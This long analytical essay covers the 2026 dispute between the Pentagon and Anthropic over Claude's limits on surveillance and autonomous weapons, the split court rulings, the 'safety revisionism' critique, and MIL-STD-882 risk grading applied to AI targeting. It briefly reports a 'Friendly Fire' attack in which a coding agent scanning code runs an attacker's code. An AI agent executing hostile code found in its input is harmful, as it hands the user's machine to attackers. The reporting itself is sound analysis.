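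He had met Hegseth two days before. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

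Amodei refused. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

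The Pentagon justified the designation in a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also cited the company's refusal to accept the contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the courts, that operation was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

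### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon for classified networks on the evening of February 27 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's stand only hours before (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had obtained the limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic.

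The wording OpenAI published was considerably weaker. It let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and ruled out having them independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit would therefore loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. Anthropic had wanted prohibitions that applied regardless of law or policy. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater".

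Altman later admitted that the deal had been rushed, and the two sides strengthened some of the wording. In September, Evans said the signed agreement prohibits mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept maintains that the agreement still allows whatever the government considers legal. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the Pentagon redacted the entire "System Oversight" section.

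One of the public clauses lets OpenAI place its engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. These engineers might notice a forbidden use that a supplier without staff on site would miss, but they would also be helping to run the system they were supposed to keep within limits.

*After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* lists Google, xAI, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI among the companies whose models the Pentagon could use inside secure systems by May. Google's and xAI's contracts for classified work had not been released when The Intercept published its articles. Hegseth's January order covers all AI contracts, so these two very probably include an "any lawful use" clause, but any extra limits are unknown. In June, Trump extended the principle to the intelligence agencies in NSPM-11.

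Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with what their companies had done and, writing in a personal capacity, submitted a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google's employees had forced it to give up Project Maven in 2018, but this time the protests did not stop either company from signing.

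### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws, a 2010 statute known as section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, which generally can't be the first court to hear other kinds of complaint. Anthropic therefore took its wider case to Lin's court in San Francisco. Lawfare knew of no earlier designation of an American company under either law, and of no ruling on what the laws meant.

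The courts disagreed in their early rulings. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that disagreement could make an American company a potential saboteur. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply in wartime.

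Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against the company in case No. 26-1049. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of that opinion outside the court.

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under section 3252 | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 act |
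| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It can't access, change or shut down a model after delivery | It shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
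| Right to respond | Anthropic should have had a chance beforehand | A chance afterwards was enough |

The two laws explain part of the difference. Section 3252 required the Pentagon to point to an adversary, and a company that openly states its terms hardly fits that description. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about that law's definition, but it held that the 2018 act covers anyone who might manipulate a product, even with good intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the act's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

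Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 act referred to deception and subversion, because the act lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress had not meant the law to punish a contractor for being "honest and upfront" about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

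The courts also disagreed about why officials acted. The wording of the statutes can't explain this disagreement, because the First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions under any statute. Both courts considered Michael's memorandum. Lin took its complaint about the press as evidence of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the clause.

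However, Lin was judging much broader measures. A desire for reliable military software doesn't explain why the president would stop the Federal Housing Finance Agency from using Claude, or why Hegseth would forbid a defence contractor from using it for unrelated work. Michael also told Amodei in an email on March 4, the day after the formal designation, that they were "very close" to a contract. Later that spring, the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model for cybersecurity. Lin concluded that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

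The narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's systems is easier to defend as a response to the refused clause. The majority's concern about control also has some basis in how models work. Anthropic can't change a model after delivering it, but it could train the next one to refuse more. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. But the same argument applies to every AI company, which weakens it. The government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

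The underlying disagreement was over how far judges should defer to officials on national security. Lin wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check" to punish critics. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the president and the secretary should decide how to balance the risks.

The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without a security finding. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), said the correct response was "to just cancel the contract and walk away". Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The designation also let Hegseth keep Claude out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon and label Anthropic a danger to the country. Because cancelling the contract would have done neither, the designation is one of the clearest examples of securitization among the measures that critics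 attribute to the security turn.

### What has happened since the September ruling

The two rulings let Anthropic sell to civilian agencies and do ordinary business with defence contractors, but the Pentagon and its contractors still can't use Claude in military systems. The government said it would appeal against Lin's August judgment, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. It had already appealed against her March injunction.

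On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad intent (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

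Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that its clashes with the government could disrupt its business more widely, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). Other labs have probably noticed that refusing can lose them business.

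### What did Anthropic's refusal achieve?

People who trust companies' safety commitments can point out that Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million and, by its own account, far more in other business, rather than drop these two principles. They can cite this against the sceptics' common argument that a company will drop its principles as soon as a large customer objects.

But the refusal did not stop the military from doing anything that other companies' models could do. OpenAI signed within hours, and the Pentagon soon had several more suppliers. One company's limit can keep that company out of a programme, but every capable supplier would have to set the same limit to prevent the programme. Hegseth's standard clause makes that much less likely.

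Anthropic also had little means of enforcing its limits. Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic couldn't enforce technologically, and that the company couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. This helped Anthropic in court, since a company that can't see or control a model can't easily sabotage an operation, but it also left the company poorly placed to prevent misuse. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had been used in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran even after Hegseth's ban.

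Critics of military AI care more about how much Anthropic had already accepted. Its restriction on surveillance protected Americans but not foreigners. Its terms allowed offensive hacking, and its objection to autonomous weapons did not rule out helping people choose targets. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the labs had talked of "firm red lines" long after signing contracts to build autonomous systems. She doubted that the limits meant much. The term "autonomous systems" can include software that never fires a weapon, so signing those contracts did not necessarily break Anthropic's rule. But she is right that the public argument, which was about Anthropic's last two limits, concerned a small part of what the labs do for the military.

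Supporters of the Pentagon object to a company setting such limits at all. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of their limits, and a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer.

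This is a strong argument against a supplier having a say during an operation, but a weaker one against it stating in advance what it won't sell. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A refusal to sell becomes a veto only if the government has no other supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

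Khlaaf partly shares the Pentagon's objection. She told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to decide on targeting recommendations or on safeguards for military use, because these are "ultimately state obligations". Hegseth wanted companies out of such decisions to give the military more freedom, whereas Khlaaf wants the state to accept its responsibilities and meet stricter standards, including fixed limits on acceptable risk.

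The EFF supported Anthropic in court but did not want Americans to depend on the company for their privacy. After Lin's August judgment, EFF (2026) argued that military officials and an AI company should not settle people's exposure to surveillance in "closed-door contract negotiations". It blamed Congress for failing to pass privacy laws. A statute would bind the government whichever model it used, even if a company changed its policy, lost the contract or sold to a different customer.

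A statute would also change what an "any lawful use" clause permits. If Congress banned the military from buying Americans' location records to build profiles of them, the clause would no longer cover that use, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would need to negotiate a separate prohibition. A ban on autonomous weapons would have the same effect, although the EFF's proposal concerns privacy. Congress has passed neither law, so for now the only limits beyond existing law are those that a supplier insists on and the Pentagon accepts.

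## Does the language of AI safety lower military safety standards?

Anthropic's main stated reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons was that the model was not reliable enough. Since the Cold War, engineers who design reactors, aircraft and missiles have studied how to decide what is reliable enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now argue that frontier labs and AI safety organizations are undermining those engineers' methods. They argue that these groups have redefined "safety", and that armed forces that accept the new definition will deploy systems that would fail the older tests.

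The critics are right that a frontier lab's usual tests reveal little about whether a model is fit to pick targets. Their claim that the labs' vocabulary has lowered military standards is weaker, because efforts to buy weapons faster had loosened those standards long before ChatGPT existed.

### The argument

Safety engineers consider a system safe if it does not harm people, property or the environment where it operates. An international guideline defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so somebody has to decide how much risk people will tolerate before anyone can call a system safe. The risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act to reduce it.

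Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers in a democracy should calculate such risks and let society's representatives decide whether to accept them. He considered it a sign of autocracy if technical experts made the decision themselves.

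Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. A planner who looks only at the total would consider disabling one person for a year no worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Someone who counts harm by the individual would consider it much worse, because one person bears all of it. Starr thought democracies combine the two approaches, while autocracies and military organizations tend to use totals.

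No country has settled by public debate how much risk from AI it will accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the labs and AI safety groups have used their own judgement instead, and that fears of human extinction and of losing an arms race with China have distorted it. If losing the race would be a disaster, almost any number of accidents along the way can seem acceptable.

They call what happens next "safety revisionism". AI developers keep the engineers' words but replace the methods behind them.

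| Term | In safety and security engineering | As frontier labs use it, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harm from a system in a particular setting | Making a model follow human intentions, and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities |
| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one specific use | A precaution that sets its own targets, or a broad claim that models will not cause a catastrophe |
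| Red teaming | A realistic staged attack, to see whether an organization detects it and responds | Trying to get harmful answers out of a model, then adjusting its safeguards |

The difference matters because engineers test a system for a particular job. Aviation regulators certify specific aircraft designs, and no general test could clear every vehicle for every use. A model's scores on puzzles therefore can't show that it will recognize a missile launcher. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because models fail in ways that people don't and that are hard to predict. That is a good reason not to call a model safe just because it makes as few mistakes as an analyst. But a commander choosing between the two still needs to know which would cause fewer civilian deaths.

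Khlaaf and Myers West call the result a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in their paper's subtitle. Labs warn that the United States will lose its military advantage unless it adopts AI quickly. The armed forces then skip tests to save time and end up with unreliable systems that adversaries can tamper with, which leaves the country weaker against China. Khlaaf and Myers West see a similar irony in the labs' talk of helping democracies stay ahead. If technologists decide how many deaths are acceptable, they govern risk the way Starr thought autocracies did.

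There is some evidence for the danger of tampering. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute published an attack called "Friendly Fire", in which an AI agent asked to scan open-source code for security holes may run an attacker's code on the user's machine. The attack targeted coding agents, not weapons, but it shows how a tool that people install for protection can let an attacker in. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had already warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

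### How MIL-STD-882 grades risk

The US military's standard for system safety engineering is MIL-STD-882. The Department of Defense published the current version, 882E, *System Safety*, in 2012 and amended it in 2023. The standard covers hardware and software from design to disposal, but binds a supplier only if the contract requires it.

Engineers first list the hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to accidental death, injury or damage, and grade the worst result of each:

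- **Catastrophic:** a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- **Marginal:** an injury that costs someone a day's work, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

The two higher grades also cover significant environmental damage.

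The engineers then estimate how likely each result is. An optional appendix gives suggested figures, which they can apply to missile firings, flight hours or another measure of use. "Frequent" means at least 1 in 10, "Probable" at least 1 in 100, "Occasional" at least 1 in 1,000 and "Remote" at least 1 in a million. Anything rarer is "Improbable". A matrix combines the two grades into a level of risk. A Catastrophic hazard is a High risk if it is Occasional or more likely, a Serious risk if it is Remote and a Medium risk if it is Improbable. It is never a Low risk, although engineers can eliminate it.

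Software gets an additional grade, because past failures are a poor guide to how often a new program will fail. Engineers consider how much control it has:

1. It acts autonomously, and nobody can reliably step in to prevent an accident.
2. It has control, but there is time for an independent safeguard to step in.
3. Someone else must complete its commands, or it supplies information for critical decisions, and the system has several independent safeguards.
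4. It only influences an operator's decisions.
5. It has no effect on safety.

More control and worse possible harm mean more analysis and testing.

Khlaaf and Myers West cite MIL-STD-882 as a standard that sets thresholds for acceptable risk, but its thresholds are less firm than that suggests. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the "appropriate acceptance authority" is willing to accept without further precautions. The process makes someone responsible for a High risk but does not forbid it. An official can approve the risk if a representative of the system's users formally agrees.

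The numbers didn't come from public debate either. A presentation published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) describes them as "done by committee (like a camel)". The one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions world, where it "seemed unapproachable". The committee jumped to it from 1 in 1,000 because there weren't enough levels to move by factors of ten. Starr himself grouped military organizations with autocracies in how they count harm. Military thresholds were probably never very democratic, which weakens the paper's contrast between past and present, though it doesn't justify leaving the decision to a lab.

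### A worked example

Suppose an army uses a language model to read intercepted messages and drone reports and suggest buildings to attack. An officer reviews each suggestion and decides whether to attack. The main hazard is that the model mistakes a home for a weapons store, which counts as Catastrophic because somebody could die.

Under the 2012 text, it was debatable whether bombing the wrong house counted as an accident, because the standard deals with "unintentional" deaths and the officer meant to bomb that house. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the 2023 amendment added a definition of civilian harm that includes deaths and injuries from military operations, and listed protection from such harm among the requirements that engineers may have to pass on to suppliers. Hales mentions no change to the grades.

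The table compares this system with one in which the same model orders strikes without review.

| | An officer decides on each suggestion | The model acts without review |
|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Software category | 3, if there are several independent safeguards | 1 |
| Required analysis | Requirements, architecture and design | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
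| Required testing | In-depth tests of safety | In-depth tests of safety |
| If nobody does this work | Officials record a Serious risk | Officials record a High risk |

Category 3 is a matter of judgement. A supplier might argue for category 4 because the model only influences the officer, which would let the supplier skip the design analysis. A sceptic could argue for category 2 or even 1 if the officer knows only what the model has supplied about a building. Either of those would require the same evidence as the system without review.

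For the version with an officer, engineers might set a maximum rate of wrong suggestions and test the model on past cases where they know the answer. Those cases would need to include poor recordings, unfamiliar dialects and places unlike those in its training data. Engineers should also test how many wrong suggestions the officers notice when they are tired or rushed. An order to check the model's suggestions is a procedure, and the standard ranks procedures and training as the least effective kind of precaution. It advises against relying on them alone for hazards that can kill.

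An invented example shows how hard the grades are to meet. Suppose that 50 of the model's 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and that every strike on a wrong target kills a civilian. Without review, 5% of strikes kill a civilian. An officer with ten minutes for each suggestion catches 40 of the errors, which lowers the rate to about 1%. An officer with a few seconds catches only 10, which lowers it to about 4%. All three rates count as Probable, so all three systems are a High risk. To get the risk down to Serious, the officer would have to catch all 50 errors, because even one mistake in 951 strikes is slightly above the limit of 1 in 1,000. Careful review could therefore save many lives without changing the grade.

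The supplier of the version without review must also analyse its code. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set in training, so an engineer could read every line of code and still not know why the model chose a building. If officials conclude that the analysis is incomplete, they must record a High risk. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work, which may be impossible to do, or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept the risk. The standard would make this system harder to field, but would not ban it.

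The Army's aviation and missile safety office has recognized such problems. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, judged that current requirements were "likely not adapted" to AI and recommended adding a method called system-theoretic process analysis. For each action in a system, engineers ask what would happen if someone took it, failed to take it, took it at the wrong time or kept it up for too long. In the example, an officer might approve the right building an hour too late, after a family had taken shelter there. A test of the model's accuracy would not reveal that danger. Mutuel considered the method only part of a solution.

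A frontier lab's capability evaluation produces very different evidence. It might test whether the model can help a novice make a nerve agent or break into a network. A reassuring result means the model would do little damage if misused, but not that it can tell a home from a weapons store. A less capable model may even get a more reassuring result on the lab's test while being worse at identifying targets.

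A lab's safety case comes closer, because it is at least an argument backed by evidence. But the claims Khlaaf and Myers West quote are that models will not undermine the lab's safety measures or "cause large-scale catastrophe". Under the military standard, a single death is catastrophic. A model that led to a mistaken killing in one of every hundred strikes could satisfy the lab's claim and still be a High risk to the army.

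### AI Now's work on strikes

The AI Now Institute has since examined how armed forces use AI in practice. On July 28, 2026, it published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project with Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. The project illustrates how AI contributes to the kill chain, soldiers' term for the series of decisions that leads to a strike.

In August, Khlaaf described the problem in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview about the project. She explained that armed forces use several programs in a row rather than a single "killer robot", and that each program passes its mistakes to the next. Suppose, with invented figures again, that four programs transcribe a call, translate it, identify the speaker and find the speaker's location. If each is right 90% of the time and nobody corrects any errors, all four will be right only about 66%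 of the time. Checks between the steps would raise that figure.

Khlaaf gives an example from Gaza of why such checks matter. Israeli forces used AI to translate intercepted Arabic, and it confused something like "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught the error. She worries that people under pressure often won't catch such errors, because they tend to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for other evidence, a habit known as automation bias. She therefore considers the distinction between a system that advises an officer and an autonomous weapon "pretty superficial in practice".

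Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The speed of those decisions makes his assurance less comforting. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Many officers can share that work, so each may have longer than 3.6 seconds to approve a target. It would be more useful to know how often officers reject a suggestion.

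Khlaaf also told Democracy Now! that using systems with an accuracy of "30 to 60%" is not really different from indiscriminate targeting. Her figure is hard to apply because she did not name a system or a test, and spotting a tank in a clear picture is much easier than translating speech over a bad phone line. But if the figure is even roughly right for any program that chooses targets, that program is far below industrial norms. Khlaaf and Myers West's paper reproduces a four-level scale whose lowest level lets a safety function fail at most one time in ten.

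A death in Iraq shows how hard it is to find out what AI contributed to a strike. In February 2024, an American airstrike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI to find targets. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of The Independent's article, this was computer vision, which picks out objects in images. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent condolences to his family. But a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent, which investigated the killing, that the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in any specific strike.

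Nobody has shown that an algorithm caused this death, so the case supports AI Now's concerns about accountability more than its concerns about accuracy. Under MIL-STD-882, engineers must keep a record of hazards throughout a system's life and reassess them after accidents. They can't do that properly if nobody records which strikes the system influenced.

The war in Iran has raised similar doubts. Khlaaf said it was unclear whether AI had contributed to the strike on a school in Minab. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that the US military was using Maven, its AI targeting system, to help supply information on targets in Iran, but says it was unclear exactly how. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that misunderstandings about AI in these strikes distract from the bigger question of how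 much deliberation armed forces are giving up for speed.

### Have the labs' tests replaced the military's?

The vocabulary of AI safety has lowered military standards only if officials have accepted the labs' tests in place of their own. The best evidence in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. The group took a "capabilities evaluation" approach, and the Pentagon then set up a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" but published little about its testing methods. The paper does not identify a weapon that officials approved because of a lab's safety case or red teaming. Its claim that familiar words can mislead the officials responsible for risk is plausible but remains a prediction.

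Labs wrote their capability thresholds to determine when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards against misuse and loss of control. Leaving target recognition out of a test about nerve agents is a defect only if a lab or its customer treats a good result as proof that the model is ready for combat. Khlaaf and Myers West think using the term "safety case" in defence work encourages this mistake, because the term implies compliance with military standards. Their concern has become more pressing since the labs signed contracts to help the Pentagon forecast AI's risks.

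Anthropic's stand on autonomous weapons does not fit Khlaaf and Myers West's argument well, because the lab wanted a stricter standard than the Pentagon did. Some AI safety researchers have also borrowed safety engineers' methods, not just their terms. In 2022 Khlaaf herself worked with Miles Brundage of OpenAI and others to adapt hazard analysis to models that write code. She and Myers West accept that such work can be constructive. They also acknowledge that engineers led by Ibrahim Habli have tried to make safety arguments about general-purpose AI easier to verify, but object that the group offers no concrete risk thresholds.

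The Pentagon has kept its own rules. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited MIL-STD-882E in safety instructions dated May 1. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, from the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, lists a December 2024 instruction on operational testing and a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, an unofficial guide, says programme staff must assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons in the same process as other hazards. It is harder to judge from outside whether they do this well, especially since the Pentagon took its old weapons test reports offline.

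Applying the old rules more strictly would not solve everything. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that AI systems "resist traditional testing" because simulations and formal methods can only partly assess them. It concludes that an armed force can't comply with the laws of war if it fields a system whose behaviour it doesn't sufficiently understand. On that view, a model that engineers can't test properly should not be used for targeting, whereas MIL-STD-882 would let an official accept the risk.

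### Safety language or procurement policy?

The Pentagon has weakened the military standard before, for reasons unrelated to AI. Version 882D, issued in February 2000, followed a policy called Acquisition Reform. The new version specified what suppliers had to achieve but not how, and dropped the previous version's detailed safety tasks. The NDIA presentation reports that people considered it too "watered-down" and includes the admission that "we overdid it". The 2012 version restored the tasks, but suppliers have to perform only those named in their contracts.

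Procurement policy has since kept up the pressure by requiring federal agencies to use outside standards where practical, so a Pentagon working group looked for one that could replace 882E. Hales reports that in 2022 the group rejected the only serious candidate, which had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone's approval before exposing people to known hazards. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that the group found 62 gaps in the existing standard and describe plans for a possible revision. These officials were trying to keep a strict standard and improve it.

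Mutuel writes that the Army now wants to buy finished products quickly and update software continuously, while its own staff are losing expertise. If a supplier replaces a model every few months, engineers may barely finish analysing one version before the next arrives.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has added to the hurry. In a speech at SpaceX, he promised to win the race by creating an "AI-first warfighting force". The *2025 Annual Report* of DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes "a new sense of urgency" in testing and attributes it partly to his changes in procurement. Hegseth can justify all of this by appealing directly to speed, so he doesn't need a new definition of safety.

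Khlaaf and Myers West suggest that the labs' language might have helped Vice President Vance dismiss "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. In the same speech, he called for "reliable power plants", which depend on safety engineering. They think he could mock safety because talk of alignment and hypothetical dangers had separated the word from its practical meaning. That may be partly true, but Vance was also arguing against regulation, and had reason to dismiss safety whatever the word meant.

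Procurement policy therefore explains hasty military adoption better than the vocabulary of AI safety does. Labs probably contributed more by promoting the idea of an arms race, which gives officials a reason to hurry. *Fission for Algorithms*, published by the AI Now Institute in November 2025, describes a similar pattern in civilian nuclear power, the field where Starr developed his thresholds. It found that the government was undermining nuclear regulation to serve the AI industry. The pressure there came from the demand for electricity, not from a change in what "safety" means.

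In their 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West propose that legislatures, courts and civil society decide together how much risk from AI, including how many deaths, is acceptable in a given use. They admit that this could take decades. Congress has begun with narrower measures. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, describe steps by senators to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, but find important gaps in the protection of civilians. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. MIL-STD-882 binds suppliers only through their contracts, so Congress could start by requiring it in every contract for AI that helps to choose targets. It could also require the armed forces to record which strikes used such a system.

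## How have AI safety researchers answered?

AI safety researchers have answered the critics in several ways, some of which conflict. Some defend narrow government institutes as a sensible division of work, or as the most that a hostile government would tolerate. Others think it is right to view AI as a matter of national security. Others want to work with AI ethics researchers, or agree with them that a race with China is a bad reason to hurry. In the autumn of 2026, several well-known safety researchers also turned against the frontier labs, mainly because the labs were racing to build systems that might be impossible to control, rather than because they worked for the military.

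### Leaving discrimination to regulators

The argument for narrow institutes is that different harms take different resources and powers to investigate. Testers need biologists, secure buildings and early access to a model to find out whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Checking whether a bank's software unfairly turns down Black applicants requires the bank's records and the legal power to demand them. Neither AISI nor CAISI has had that power, so a regulator would be better at investigating the bank.

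Officials have stated this view most plainly. Ian Hogarth came close to stating it when he said AISI had always focused on security, and Baroness Lloyd stated the other part when she told the House of Lords that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems. Many safety researchers divide the work the same way in practice. The Obsolete Newsletter observes, in its introduction to an interview, that many people who work on existential risk don't really focus on AI's immediate harms.

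The division works only if someone also addresses the less severe harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments are setting up taskforces and drafting "risk templates for hypothetical future systems", while workers' protections and limits on algorithmic surveillance depend on increasingly inadequate laws. It acknowledges that President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination. But although the government cared about both kinds of harm, it set a firmer rule for the severe ones, with compulsory reports on safety tests that applied only to developers of the largest models.

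Events since then have strengthened the objection. In Britain, no body with early access to frontier models has announced plans to repeat AISI's test for biased career advice. In the United States, the EEOC and the CFPB have given up the legal doctrine best suited to catching biased software. Surveys showing that talk of extinction doesn't distract the public don't rebut the objection, which is about what agencies do.

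Still, the American regulators retreated for reasons unrelated to safety institutes, and a rejected job applicant in Ohio would be no better off if AISI had kept its bias tests. The defence describes a reasonable way to organize a government. But anyone who relies on it also has to care whether the regulators have enough staff, and ought to object when the EEOC loses its statisticians.

### Keeping the testers employed

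In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute looked likely to close. Reporters had learned that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, starting with those on probation, and most of the institute's staff were still on probation. Meyer (2025) collected the protests in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

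Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said the cuts would deprive the country of "the eyes and ears we need" to spot when AI might trigger nuclear and biological risks. He thought they would do immense harm to national security for trivial savings. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Neither man mentioned discrimination in the statements Meyer quotes.

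AI safety researchers were choosing arguments for officials who might dislike the word "safety" but still listen to a warning about biological threats or China. Vice President Vance had just given his Paris speech, at a summit to which the institute's staff had not been invited. A former Commerce Department official warned Axios about the danger of being "allergic" to the word.

The institute survived, and in June Howard Lutnick gave it a list of mostly security tasks. This is consistent with security arguments having saved it, but Lutnick might have kept it anyway. Weeks before the protests, he had said at his confirmation hearing that he wanted light standards for AI like those for cybersecurity.

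The institute's defenders also had other arguments available. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, defended the institute without mentioning weapons or China. She said it played a "basic, commonsense role" in making sure AI tools were safe and effective, and that closing it would not make American companies more competitive. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. "Reliability" might have been as acceptable to Republicans as "security", and it applies equally to a hiring program and a model with knowledge of biology.

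The critics' best reply is that once an office exists to protect national security, officials can cite national security when they tell it to stop publishing, as they did with CAISI in June 2026. Advocates who made the national security argument to save the office had no control over how others would use that argument.

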